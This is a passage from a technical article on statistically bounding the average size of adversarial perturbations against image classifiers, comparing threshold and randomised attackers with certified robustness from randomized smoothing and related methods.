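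They state the inequality for outcomes of 0 or 1. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) has the same inequality under a more general condition, which Hoeffding's lemma shows that any quantity in an interval of length 1 satisfies once its mean has been subtracted. We can therefore apply it to attack sizes divided by R. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever rule the researcher uses to stop at n, the test-set average differs from μ by at most

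R √( [0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8] / n ).

For n = 10,000, R = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this margin is 0.0133, compared with Hoeffding's 0.0076. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is always larger than the two-sided Hoeffding margin for the same number of samples. The first logarithm must be natural, like the second. In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues differentiate both as if they were base 10. Using base 10 would give a margin of 0.0088, which the theorem doesn't support.

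A researcher who plans the checks in advance can get a smaller margin from the union bound. With ten checks, the margin is 0.0093 at 10,000 images. Even with a check after every image, it is 0.0131, slightly smaller than the stopping inequality's margin. The stopping inequality is more useful when there is no maximum sample size.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) study the general form of this repair in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. A confidence sequence gives an interval for each sample size, and with the stated probability, all of these intervals contain the true value. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes, an analyst can keep recomputing the interval and stop at a time that depends on the data.

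The betting bound also remains valid no matter when sampling stops, provided the stake is fixed in advance. If the gambler bets against the true mean, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With a stake of 0.25, the margin in the example is about 0.011 after 2,000 images and 0.0038 after 10,000, both well below the margins from the stopping inequality. Gaffke's bound requires the number of inputs to be fixed in advance.

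An unexplained sample size, such as 3,700 out of 10,000 available images, may be a sign of early stopping. Running out of computing time is harmless only if it is unrelated to the attack sizes. If difficult images take longer and need larger changes, a time limit can leave out images that would have raised the average. The researcher should decide in advance which images to use and how to record an attack that runs out of time.

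### Attacking part of the test set

Researchers often run slow attacks, such as the adaptive attack of Kumar and colleagues, on only part of a test set. The bound still holds if they select the images at random and set n to the number of images attacked. With 1,000 of 10,000 images attacked and R = 0.5, the margin is 0.024. Using n = 10,000 would give 0.0076, which is too small.

The margin also depends on whether the target is the average over the full test set or the expected attack size μ. The average that Kumar and colleagues plotted in 2022 covered every test image, so it needed no margin as a statement about the test set. If the researcher attacks only a random subset, even a statement about the test set needs a margin, because the average over the remaining images is unknown. The subset is drawn without replacement, so its images are not independent draws from the test set, but Hoeffding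 proved in his 1963 paper that his inequality also holds for such samples.

A random subset of a random sample is itself a random sample from the population, so a single margin with n = 1,000 is enough to bound μ. Bounding the full test-set average first and then adding a second margin for the population is also valid, but it gives an unnecessarily high bound.

The bound can fail when the selection of images depends on their attack sizes. Attacking only images that the model classifies correctly is common and mostly harmless. If the attacker leaves misclassified images unchanged, their attack size is zero, so the mean over correctly classified images is at least μ. An upper bound on that mean is also an upper bound on μ, though a somewhat loose one. Leaving out images because they were hard to attack lowers the mean and can make the bound false.

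### Deployment data unlike the test data

The bound applies to the population from which the test images were drawn. If the model is later used on different images, such as darker photographs or new types of object, their mean attack size may be higher. A larger test set from the original source won't reveal this.

If some deployment inputs come from a new source, we can still bound the mean attack size when we know its range and the share of new inputs. Suppose a share η of the inputs are new and the rest follow the test population, which has mean μ. The deployment mean is then at most (1 − η)μ + ηR, its value when every new input has the largest possible attack size, R. With η = 10% and R = 0.5, substituting the bound of 0.1876 for μ gives 0.219.

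A change in the mix of classes is easier to handle. CIFAR-10's test set has exactly 1,000 images of each of its ten classes, so its average estimates μ for a population in which the classes are equally common. The fixed class counts don't invalidate Hoeffding's inequality, because it requires the inputs to be independent but doesn't require them to be identically distributed. The proof of Gaffke's bound doesn't strictly cover fixed class counts.

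Suppose that in deployment one class makes up 55% of the images and the other nine make up 5% each. The researcher can average the attack sizes within each class and combine the ten averages using these shares as weights. The sum of the squared weights rises from 0.1 to 0.325, which raises the margin from 0.0076 to 0.0137. This works only if the images within each class still come from the same distribution as in the test set.

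For any less predictable change, the researcher needs a sample of the deployment data. Even a small sample can reveal a large mismatch. With 100 deployment images and R = 0.5, the Hoeffding margin is 0.076, so if the average attack size were 0.35, the researcher could conclude with 99% confidence that the deployment mean is above 0.27.

The comparison in Kumar and colleagues' graph doesn't depend on deployment data, because the certified accuracies and the attack on the undefended model refer to the same source of images. Applying either curve to another source would require measuring both again on that source.

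## Designing an attack whose expected size needs no estimate

Many of the faults described in the previous section matter because the bound on the attack size is estimated from test inputs. An attacker can avoid them by following a rule that limits the expected size before anyone collects data. Kumar and colleagues call this bounding a shift "by construction", and they call the method covered so far "by estimation". They tried both methods on the undefended model.

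### The randomised attacker

The second attacker also begins with the Carlini–Wagner attack. Let s be the size of the change that attack finds on an image, with s = 0 if it fails, and let γ be the budget. The attacker then applies this rule:

- if s ≤ γ, make the change;
- if s > γ, make the change with probability γ/s, and otherwise leave the image alone.

γ now limits the average size of the changes, and individual changes can be much larger. With γ = 0.1876, an image that needs a change of 0.8 gets the full change with probability 0.1876/0.8 ≈ 23% and is otherwise left as it is.

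The proof that γ bounds the expected attack size takes two cases. If s ≤ γ, the attack size is s, which is at most γ. If s > γ, the attack size is s with probability γ/s and zero otherwise, so its expected value is

(γ/s) × s + (1 − γ/s) × 0 = γ.

The expected size on any image is therefore the smaller of s and γ, so its average μ over any population is at most γ. The pairing argument from the first section still applies if each image is paired with whatever the attacker returns for it, so the Wasserstein distance is also at most γ.

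This proof uses no test set, confidence level or range. In the earlier example where no fixed margin worked, one input in a million needs a change of size one million. The randomised attacker makes that change with probability γ/1,000,000, so those inputs add only a millionth of γ to the mean.

The attacker cannot use a probability larger than γ/s, because by Markov's inequality, if the expected size on an image is at most γ, a change of size s or more occurs with probability at most γ/s. When s is the size of the minimal perturbation, no attacker with the same limit on each image's expected size can fool the classifier on that image more often.

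### What the guarantee costs

In the invented example, a threshold of 0.5 fooled 90% of the images, with a Hoeffding bound of 0.1876. If the randomised attacker declares the same budget, the results are as follows:

| Size needed s | Share of images | Chance of attack | Images fooled | Contribution to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 100% | 40.0% | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 93.8% | 28.1% | 0.056 |
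| 0.4 | 20% | 46.9% | 9.4% | 0.038 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 23.5% | 2.3% | 0.019 |
| Total | 100% | | 79.9% | 0.153 |

The randomised attacker fools about 80% of the images, ten percentage points fewer than the threshold attacker.

Most of the loss comes from unused budget. The easiest images need only 0.1 each, and the rule cannot transfer the remaining 0.0876 to other images. These images make up 40% of the population, so an average of 0.035 goes unused, which lowers μ from 0.1876 to 0.153. The unused part of the threshold attacker's declared budget is only the Hoeffding margin, 0.0076.

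The other cause is that the attacker uses some of the budget on hard images. The last group uses 0.019 and adds 2.3 points of error, while the same amount used on images that need 0.4 would add 4.7 points. An attacker who used the full 0.153 on the images that need the least would cause errors on 83.1% of all images. Using budget on hard images therefore accounts for 3.3 points of the difference, and using less of the budget accounts for the other 6.9.

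The loss has a limit when the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeds on every image. For any s ≥ 0, the chance of an attack is at least 1 − s/(4γ). This is obvious for s ≤ γ, where the chance is 1, and for larger s it is a rearrangement of (s − 2γ)² ≥ 0. Averaging over the population shows that the randomised attacker fools at least

1 − (mean of s)/(4γ)

of the images. If γ equals the mean of s, which is enough for an attacker with perfect allocation to fool every image, the randomised attacker fools at least 75%. The worst case is a population in which half of the images need almost no change and the other half need 2γ. There is no such floor when the search often fails, because failed images use none of the budget and the rule cannot spend it elsewhere.

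### The two attackers in the published comparison

Kumar and colleagues plot the undefended model's accuracy under each attacker beside the certified accuracies of their protected models, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They report a large gap between the curves for the threshold attacker. They present the plots for the randomised attacker without discussing them, and do not quantify the difference between the two attacks.

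The theory does predict its direction. At the same true mean, the randomised attacker cannot do better than one who spends the budget on the images that need the smallest changes first. Declaring γ when μ is smaller also moves the randomised attacker's points further to the right. With thousands of test images, where the Hoeffding margin is small, the randomised attacker's dashed line should usually be the higher of the two, and the gap between it and the certified curves above should be smaller. A gap that remains under this attacker is stronger evidence in one respect, because an underestimate of the attack size cannot have caused it.

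### Flipping the coin correctly

The guarantee holds only if the attacker makes the random choice once per image, with a fresh random number, and accepts the outcome.

Repeating the random choice until the attack goes ahead breaks the rule. With ten tries, an image that needs a change of 0.8 would receive it with probability 1 − 0.7655^10 ≈ 93%, so the expected size would be about 0.74, four times the budget. Running the experiment with several random seeds and reporting the run with the lowest accuracy is a milder form of the same mistake.

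Sharing one random number across all images causes a different problem. Suppose the attacker draws a single u between 0 and 1 and attacks every image with u < γ/s. This is equivalent to s < γ/u, so the attacker is a threshold attacker with a random threshold. If u is 0.2, the threshold is 0.938, the attacker attacks every image in the example, and the average size is 0.26. The average over all possible values of u is still within the budget, but the accuracy in this run is measured under an attack that exceeds it.

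Even with a correct procedure, the average size on a test set can exceed γ. If every image needs more than γ, the expected size is exactly γ, and the average over a large test set will exceed it about half the time. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies to the expected size.

### Combining construction with estimation

A researcher who accepts some probability of failure can recover part of the unused budget. The expected size on image i is min(s_i, γ), which is known once the Carlini–Wagner attack has run. These values are in [0, γ] and their population mean is exactly μ, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with R = γ.

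In the example, their average is 0.1526 and the margin is 0.1876 × 0.01517 ≈ 0.0028, so the 99% upper bound is about 0.155. The randomised attacker still succeeds on 80% of the images, but its point on the graph moves from 0.1876 to 0.155.

Clipping also uses the formula min(s, γ), but it gave a false bound in the section on ranges because the attack made the full change while the researcher recorded a smaller one. In this design, min(s, γ) is the attack's true expected size on the image, because the attack makes large changes only some of the time.

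### Hard caps

A simpler approach is to forbid any change larger than the budget. This requires no random numbers and, unlike the randomised attacker, limits the size of every individual change.

Kumar and colleagues used such a cap for their poisoned training data. Each of the attacker's 20 steps is one tenth of the budget long, so the total change could reach twice the budget without the projection after each step. The cap probably weakens the attack less here than it would weaken an attack on a finished classifier, because there is no clear size at which poisoning succeeds on a single image.

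Against the classifier in the example, the cap costs a great deal. An attacker who may never exceed 0.1876 can fool only the images that need 0.1. The following table compares the attackers at the same declared budget, assuming that the population has the same mix as the 10,000 test images:

| Attacker | Quantity limited to 0.1876 | Images fooled | True mean μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Every change | 40% | 0.04 |
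| Randomised | Expected change on each image | 80% | 0.153 |
| Threshold of 0.5 with Hoeffding | Average over the population, at 99% confidence | 90% | 0.18 |

Weaker restrictions let the attacker fool more images, and only the last one requires an estimate of the attack size.

### Random shifts of known mean size

An attacker can also know the mean size by drawing the changes from a distribution chosen in advance. Kumar and colleagues did this for changes in colour in 2022, a year before they published the randomised attacker. Their colour shift takes one number each for red, green and blue, multiplies each channel by 2 raised to the power of its number, and then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. For example, the numbers 1, −1 and 0 double red, halve green and leave blue unchanged before rescaling.

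They measure the size of a colour shift by the ℓ2 norm of these three numbers instead of the change in pixel values. If each number is an independent normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the norm has the mean

2√2 σ/√π ≈ 1.596σ.

To see this, set σ = 1. The norm r has the density √(2/π) r² e^(−r²/2), so its mean is √(2/π) times the integral of r³ e^(−r²/2) from zero to infinity. The integral is 2, which gives the formula. For a mean size of 1, a researcher chooses σ = √π/(2√2) ≈ 0.627.

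A shift in brightness and saturation has two parameters, and its size is the sum of their absolute values. If both are uniform between 0 and b, each has mean b/2, so the mean size is b.

The formula for colour overstates the Wasserstein distance. Adding the same constant to all three numbers multiplies the whole image by a common factor, which the rescaling removes. The distance between two images is the norm of the smallest shift that turns one into the other, so it excludes this common part. The remaining part is a normal vector in two dimensions, whose mean norm is σ√(π/2) ≈ 1.253σ, about 79% of the stated value. The error is conservative because it places the undefended model too far to the right.

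Kumar and colleagues used these random shifts to compare the certified accuracy of a protected model with the measured accuracy of an ordinary model and of a model trained on randomly shifted images. The certified accuracy was often higher than the ordinary model's accuracy. For small shifts, it was also reasonably close to the accuracy of the model trained on shifted images, and for changes of hue the two were almost the same.

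A random shift is chosen without regard to the model's errors, so it is a much weaker test than an attack. For example, adding independent normal noise to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gives a mean ℓ2 size of 0.1876 when σ ≈ 0.0034, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 intensities. Noise this faint would probably change very few predictions, whereas the threshold attacker in the example fools the model on 90% of the images with the same mean size. Random shifts are better suited to questions about natural variation, such as lighting, where nobody is choosing the worst case.

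### When to prefer construction

Fixing the attack's expected size by construction is the only option when a claim about that size must have no failure probability. It is also convenient for a curve with many points. With twenty budgets, for example, the researcher needs no union bound for size and can choose each point's exact position on the horizontal axis.

The guarantee also holds under most of the faults that invalidate an estimate. Duplicate images, early stopping and tuning on the test set can all change s, but the expected size is at most γ for any value of s. For the same reason, the size bound also holds for deployment data from a different source. The same faults can bias the accuracy measured on the test set, and accuracy may differ on the deployment data.

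Setting the expected size by construction is also preferable when the range of sizes is unknown. For example, the size of a colour shift has no natural upper limit, so an attack that searches for harmful colour changes would need either a cap or the randomised rule before Hoeffding's inequality could bound its mean size. The randomised rule needs only the size of the change found on each image.

The advantage is less consistent for small test sets. With 100 images in the same proportions as in the example, the margin for a threshold of 0.5 is 0.076 and the bound is 0.256, above the budget of 0.1876. Lowering the threshold to just above 0.4 only reduces the bound to 0.241. The threshold attacker therefore has to leave out the images that need an attack of size 0.4, and fools 70% of images, compared with 80% for the randomised attacker. At a budget of 0.256, the threshold attacker fools 90%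 and the randomised attacker 86%. Which attacker fools more images thus depends on the budget, and an inequality sharper than Hoeffding's would favour the threshold attacker, which relies on an estimate.

All of these constructions still require an estimate of how often the attack succeeds. If the researcher makes the random choices and records whether each prediction is right or wrong, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper confidence bound on the undefended model's accuracy. Averaging each image's probability of a correct prediction, without making the random choices, is less noisy. Each successfully attacked image contributes 0 if s ≤ γ and 1 − γ/s otherwise, while an image on which the search failed contributes 1. One run of the Carlini–Wagner attack is enough to compute this average for every budget.

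These contributions lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with R = 1. With 10,000 images, the estimated accuracy of 20.1% gives a 99% upper bound of about 21.7%. With 100 images the bound is 35.3%, so a small test set still limits what the researcher can conclude, even when the attack size is known to be within the budget.

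## What a certificate guarantees that an attack measurement does not

An attack measurement and a certificate both give an accuracy at a certain budget, but the measurement is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, while the certificate is a lower bound. A measurement concerns one attack on one model. If that attack lowers the accuracy to 10%, the worst-case accuracy at that budget is at most 10%. A certificate covers every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the certified accuracy is 50%, none of them can lower the model's accuracy below 50%.

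Both statements may carry a failure probability, but a certificate covers all attacks within the budget at once. Kumar and colleagues usually allow a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, allow the same chance for each image they certify, and compare their results with a method by Eric Wong and colleagues whose certificates have no failure probability. A certificate that does have one can be wrong if the sample was unlucky, but otherwise it holds for every attack within the budget.

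### One statement about size and accuracy

In the invented example, the Hoeffding bound of 0.1876 covers only the attack size. The 10% accuracy is also an estimate from 10,000 images. To cover both at 99% confidence, a researcher can allow each a failure probability of 0.5%. The square root in Hoeffding's formula is then √(ln(200)/20,000) ≈ 0.0163. The margin for the size is 0.5 × 0.0163 ≈ 0.0081. The accuracy is an average of zeros and ones, so its range is 1 and its margin is 1.63 percentage points.

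With 99% confidence, the threshold attack has an expected size of at most about 0.188 and leaves the undefended model with an accuracy of at most about 11.6%. By the pairing inequality, some shift within a Wasserstein distance of 0.188 lowers the model's accuracy at least that far. These bounds do not determine how much more damage another shift of the same size could do.

### Why random noise limits the damage

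Kumar and colleagues' protected model adds random noise to the input and then runs an ordinary classifier, called the base model, on the result. It does this once per prediction. Their Theorem 1 limits how much the accuracy of such a model can change when the data change. For every distribution D̃ within a Wasserstein distance ε of the original distribution D,

|accuracy under D − accuracy under D̃| ≤ ψ(ε).

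The function ψ depends on the noise. For independent normal noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value,

ψ(ε) = erf( ε / (2√2 σ) ),

where erf is the error function. In more familiar terms, ψ(ε) is the probability that a normal variable with standard deviation σ falls within ε/2 of its mean.

The proof has three steps:

1. **One image.** Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance d. The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. One such event is that the base model classifies the noisy image correctly, so the chance of a correct prediction changes by at most the total variation between the noise around the old image and the noise around the new one. The two clouds of noise differ only along the line that joins their centres, which reduces the calculation to one dimension and gives ψ(d).
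2. **The whole population.** If the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, some pairing of original and shifted images has an average distance of at most ε. The labels in a pair agree with probability 1, because a mismatch would have infinite distance. The change in accuracy is the average change over the pairs, so it is at most the average of ψ(d).
3. **From an average of ψ to ψ of an average.** The curve of ψ rises steeply at first and then flattens, so it is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. The average of ψ(d) is therefore at most ψ(ε).

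The attack sizes in the example illustrate the last step. With σ = 0.25, ψ is 15.9% for a change of 0.1, 31.1% for 0.2 and 57.6% for 0.4. Weighted by their shares of the images, these average 27.2%, which is below ψ(0.18) = 28.1%. Varying the size of the change across images helped the attacker greatly against the undefended model, but under Theorem 1 it only lowers the limit on the damage.

The theorem holds for any base model, including a network of any size. The guarantee comes entirely from the overlap between the noise distributions around the original and altered images. Without noise, two different images have no overlap, so ψ is 1 for any change and the bound guarantees nothing. With σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 size of 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9, over 70 times the average attack size in the example. Cohen and colleagues describe the noise as drowning out the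 much smaller adversarial change.

Other kinds of noise have their own ψ. Kumar and colleagues randomise hue by rotating each image's colours by an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle. An attacker's earlier hue shift doesn't change the distribution of the result, so ψ is zero, and their best model has a certified accuracy of 87.9% for hue shifts of any size.

Because the theorem limits changes in both directions, it can also bound accuracy on clean images from accuracy on altered ones. In the experiment on poisoned training data, the person training the model can measure accuracy only on altered images. Suppose it is at least 90%, with σ = 0.4 and a budget of 0.2. Then ψ(0.2) ≈ 19.7%, so the model's accuracy on clean images is at least about 70%. An attacker with that budget cannot make the data "unlearnable" for a model that reaches 90% on the altered images.

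### Estimating the clean accuracy

To get a numerical bound from Theorem 1, Kumar and colleagues need the protected model's accuracy on the original distribution. They draw a labelled image, add noise once, check the prediction, and repeat this n times. From the number of correct predictions, k, they compute a lower confidence bound on this accuracy and subtract ψ(ε).

The Clopper–Pearson method gives the lower bound on accuracy. If a model gets k of n predictions right, the method finds the accuracy p at which the probability of getting k or more right is exactly α. A lower accuracy would make a count that high even less likely, so p is a lower bound with confidence 1 − α. For example, 8,130 correct predictions out of 10,000 give a bound of about 80.1% at 99.9% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 79.4%.

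The same method also gives an upper bound. For the undefended model, which made 1,000 correct predictions out of 10,000, the upper bound at 99.5% confidence falls from Hoeffding's 11.6% to about 10.8%. Hoeffding's margin is larger because it allows for an accuracy near 50%, where the variance is highest.

The clean accuracy is the only quantity in this certificate that needs estimating. The budget ε is an input to the formula, so there is no need to compute a Wasserstein distance or run an attack.

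### The comparison in numbers

Suppose the smoothed model has clean accuracy of at least 80% and σ = 0.25. At ε = 0.188, ψ(ε) ≈ 29.3%, so the model's accuracy is at least about 51% under every attack with expected size at most ε. The next table repeats the calculation for the four thresholds in the example. Each row gives the joint statement for the undefended model at 99% confidence, with the range set to that row's threshold.

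| Threshold γ | Expected size at most | Undefended accuracy at most | Smoothed accuracy at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.042 | 61.6% | 73.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 31.6% | 63.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 11.6% | 50.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.276 | 1.6% | 38.1% |

Every bound in the table errs in favour of the undefended model. If the 80% figure has a failure probability of 0.1%, all the values in a row hold together with 98.9% confidence.

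Without an attack, though, smoothing lowers accuracy by up to 20 points in the example, where the undefended model is always right. The certificate also guarantees nothing beyond a budget of about 0.64, where ψ reaches 80%. More noise extends the guarantee to larger budgets but makes images harder to classify. With σ = 0.5, the loss at a budget of 0.188 would be only 14.9 points, but the guarantee there would improve only if clean accuracy stayed above about 65.6%.

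Kumar and colleagues make the same comparison in their graphs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, between a protected model's lowest possible accuracy under all attacks and the undefended model's accuracy under one attack. The large gap between the two doesn't show how accurate the protected models would be under the worst attack. That accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and their accuracy under the adaptive attack that Kumar and colleagues also ran.

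### Certificates for individual images

Cohen and colleagues use the same normal noise to make a different promise. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that the base model is most likely to choose when noise is added to the image. If that class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, the answer cannot change under any perturbation smaller than

σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal variable. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32.

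The radius comes from the worst base model compatible with p, which is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of size d lowers the probability of the original class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than the radius. Since the base model could be this classifier, no larger radius can be proved from p alone.

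A computer can only estimate p, so Cohen and colleagues classify 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a Clopper–Pearson lower bound. Even when all the copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.81σ. Their summary table lists a radius of 2.0 for σ = 0.5, where the limit is 1.91, so the noise level in that entry is probably a misprint.

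The 0.1% failure probability also means something different in each method. For Cohen and colleagues, it is the chance that the noise draws for one image produce a false radius, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false radii. For Kumar and colleagues, it is the chance that the sample of images and noise overstates the model's accuracy on the whole population.

The two methods also differ in computing time. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on a single graphics card, or about 42 hours for the full test set. In colour experiments, Kumar and colleagues computed a population certificate from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds, because each sample needs only one noisy copy.

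This method takes less computation, but its guarantee about any particular image is weaker. An average budget of 0.188 lets an attacker change 1% of the images by 18.8 each, and Theorem 1 doesn't cover those images individually. The protected model's answers are also random. If the base model is right on 60% of the noisy copies of an image, a single draw is right 60% of the time, while the majority vote over many copies is almost always right.

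Per-image certificates do give some protection against an attacker with an average budget. Let A(r) be the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Fooling any of these images costs at least r, so an attacker with average budget ε can fool at most a share ε/r of them, and the accuracy is at least

A(r) − ε/r.

One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers has a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0. Against an attacker with an average budget of 0.188, it would therefore keep an accuracy of at least about 18% on the images they tested. Kumar and colleagues designed Theorem 1 for average budgets, so it doesn't require this conversion from a fixed radius.

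### What a stronger attack changes

A certificate remains true when someone invents a better attack. An attack measurement does too, but conclusions that a researcher drew from it may no longer hold.

Suppose a weak attack on the undefended model finds changes twice as large as necessary, so that their average size is 0.52 instead of 0.26. If recorded sizes cannot exceed 2, with failed searches counted at that maximum as described in the section on ranges, the 99% Hoeffding margin is 0.030. The weak attack then gives a bound of 0.55, and an attack that finds the smallest changes gives 0.29. Both are valid upper bounds on the mean minimal perturbation. However weak the attack, the bound falls below the true mean only if the test set is unlucky. But a bound of 0.55 doesn't show that an attacker needs changes of that size, and treating it as a measure of the model's robustness would overestimate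 that robustness about twofold.

Researchers have made this mistake with real defences. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier network, had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then developed attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time, and Kumar and colleagues later used the same attacks. If each failure were counted as 55.4, the largest possible size of a change to a CIFAR-10 image, an attack that succeeds on only 0.5% of images would have given an upper bound of about 55 on the mean minimal perturbation. That bound would have been correct, but anyone who took it as a measure of strength would have thought the network almost impossible to fool.

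Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that stronger attacks had defeated most heuristic defences. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy and depends on the attack, so it may rank models in the wrong order. Adversarial training makes this more likely, because the model has been trained against a particular attack. Testing every possible change is infeasible, since by their count even a small greyscale image of a digit has more than 10^200 neighbours.

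A lower bound on the mean minimal perturbation requires certified radii. An image with a certified radius of 1.0 has a minimal perturbation of at least 1.0. The ImageNet classifier with 37% certified accuracy at that radius therefore has a mean minimal perturbation of at least 0.37 on the tested images, counting the other 63% as zero. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images. If these were a random sample, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on certified accuracy is about 32% at 99% confidence, so the population mean is at least about 0.32. Allowing for false radii lowers this bound by only 0.001.

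This lower bound applies to the smoothed classifier. For an ordinary deep network, exact verification would give the minimal perturbations themselves. But according to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Mu and Lim write that a wide gap often remains between the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from certificates, and that few models improve on both.

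### Bounding the worst loss over a population

Kumar and colleagues were not the first to certify a model against Wasserstein shifts. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bound the expected loss instead of the accuracy. Their attacker pays a price λ for each unit of change. For an input z₀, let φ(z₀) be the largest value that the attacker can reach of

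loss(z) − λ × cost of moving z₀ to z.

For any shifted input z, the loss is then at most φ(z₀) plus λ times the cost of the move. Averaging over a pairing whose mean cost is at most ρ gives

expected loss after the shift ≤ λρ + expected value of φ.

The first term depends on the budget and the second on the original data, so we can estimate the second from a sample. Sinha and colleagues prove that, when the loss is bounded, the bound with this estimate, plus an error term, holds with high probability for every budget, every penalty and every model in a chosen class. It therefore remains valid for a model trained on the same sample, whereas a Hoeffding bound on attack sizes would need inputs not used in training.

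This breadth makes the error term large. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out when they plot their certificate. The plotted curve therefore describes the sample, much like the attack sizes that Kumar and colleagues plotted in 2022. The guarantee is also limited to small or moderate shifts, because the attacker's problem is easy to solve only if the loss changes smoothly with the input and λ is high enough. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, this condition held for 98% of the training images. Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues doesn't require it, but their model must add noise to every input.

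Sinha and colleagues also have a theorem about average attack size, which is the closest to the subject here. They show that when the attack solves the problem above exactly, its mean cost on a sample is close to its mean cost over the population, again for all models in the class at once. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the attack never makes a change with a cost above M/λ, because the attacker would do better to leave the input alone. The same reasoning gave the range 1/γ for the adaptive attack of Kumar and colleagues.

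For a single fixed model and an independent test set, Hoeffding's inequality with this range gives a margin of

(M/λ) √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Even if the class contains only one model, the margin in the theorem is 4√2 ≈ 5.7 times as large as the margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality is therefore better when the model doesn't depend on the sample, but the theorem is useful when it does.

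The numbers are hard to compare with those of Kumar and colleagues, partly because the experiments use squared distance as the cost. In the invented example, the mean attack size is 0.18, while the mean squared size is 0.048, whose square root is 0.219. A bound on the mean squared size also bounds the mean size, but the reverse is not true, because a few very large changes can raise the mean square without limit even when the mean size is bounded.

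Another difference is that a small average minimal perturbation suggests a fragile model, while a small average attack size in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues suggests a stable one. Their attacker is penalized for larger changes, and when the loss rises slowly around each input, large changes add too little loss to outweigh the penalty. Their own training method produced the smallest averages, and the averages differed by orders of magnitude between training methods. Anyone comparing average attack sizes across papers therefore has to check which rule the attacker followed.

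### Guarantees for a share of inputs

An average can hide a small group of very fragile inputs, so some recent work bounds the share of such inputs instead. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) does this for predictions with confidence of at least κ, where confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its answer. The method draws a random sample and measures the distance from each input to the nearest input with a different prediction. If no prediction in the sample has both confidence of at least κ and a distance below r, then such predictions make up less than a small share s of the population. With a stated probability over the sample, this holds for all values of κ and r at once.

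The formula requires about 6,800 inputs for s = 1% and 99% confidence, regardless of the size of the network or the images. With 10,000 inputs, s falls to about 0.7%. If a single pair of κ and r were chosen in advance, finding zero cases in 10,000 would limit the share to 0.046%, so allowing the pair to be chosen afterwards makes the bound about 15 times as large.

Whether the result is a certificate depends on how the researcher measures the distance. An exact verifier finds the true distance, so the result covers every attack, but such verifiers work only on small networks. Blohm and colleagues also allow the researcher to measure the distance with an attack, which, as they note, gives only an upper bound. The result is then valid only for how often that attack succeeds within distance r, and a stronger attack could succeed more often.

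The same problem arises with text, where an attacker rewrites a sentence without changing its meaning. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) measure the size of a rewrite by how far it moves the sentence in a separate reference model. They approximate the effect of small rewrites on the attacked classifier as linear, and so calculate the smallest budget at which the predicted class can flip. The share of sentences that an attacker can flip, as a function of the budget, is a distribution function, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds it at every budget at once, as it did for the threshold attacker.

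Their result covers every direction of rewriting, but only within the linear approximation. They also compare it with searches over a finite list of actual paraphrases. Such a search can prove that a sentence is vulnerable, but failing to find an attack proves little unless the list covers the sentence's neighbourhood closely enough.

### Certificates against random changes

Some results called certificates don't concern attackers. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify language models against random changes to a prompt, such as typing errors or a different layout. A certified prompt may still fail on up to 10% of its random variants. An attacker who can choose the variant needs only one that fails, so a model could pass this test and still be easy to attack. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that passing it protects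 a model from attackers.

The guarantees use both Chebyshev's and Hoeffding's inequalities and extend from single prompts to the population. For the model Qwen-3-8B with altered text, the average population-level guarantee was 19.0% with Chebyshev's inequality and 1.6% with Hoeffding's. Correcting a systematic shift that the random changes caused in the model's outputs raised these figures to 42.8% and 15.1%.

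Hoeffding's inequality gave the smaller margin for average attack sizes, but it does worse here, probably because the guarantee has to cover individual variants, where no averaging reduces the spread. For a single value in a range of width R, Hoeffding's inequality with a 10% failure probability allows a deviation of 1.07R, which is more than the whole range. With the same failure probability, Chebyshev's inequality allows about 3.2 standard deviations, which can be much less.

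The table lists what each result covers and which random draw its failure probability refers to.

| Result | Quantity bounded | Changes covered | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound on attack size | Mean attack size over the population | One attack | Test set |
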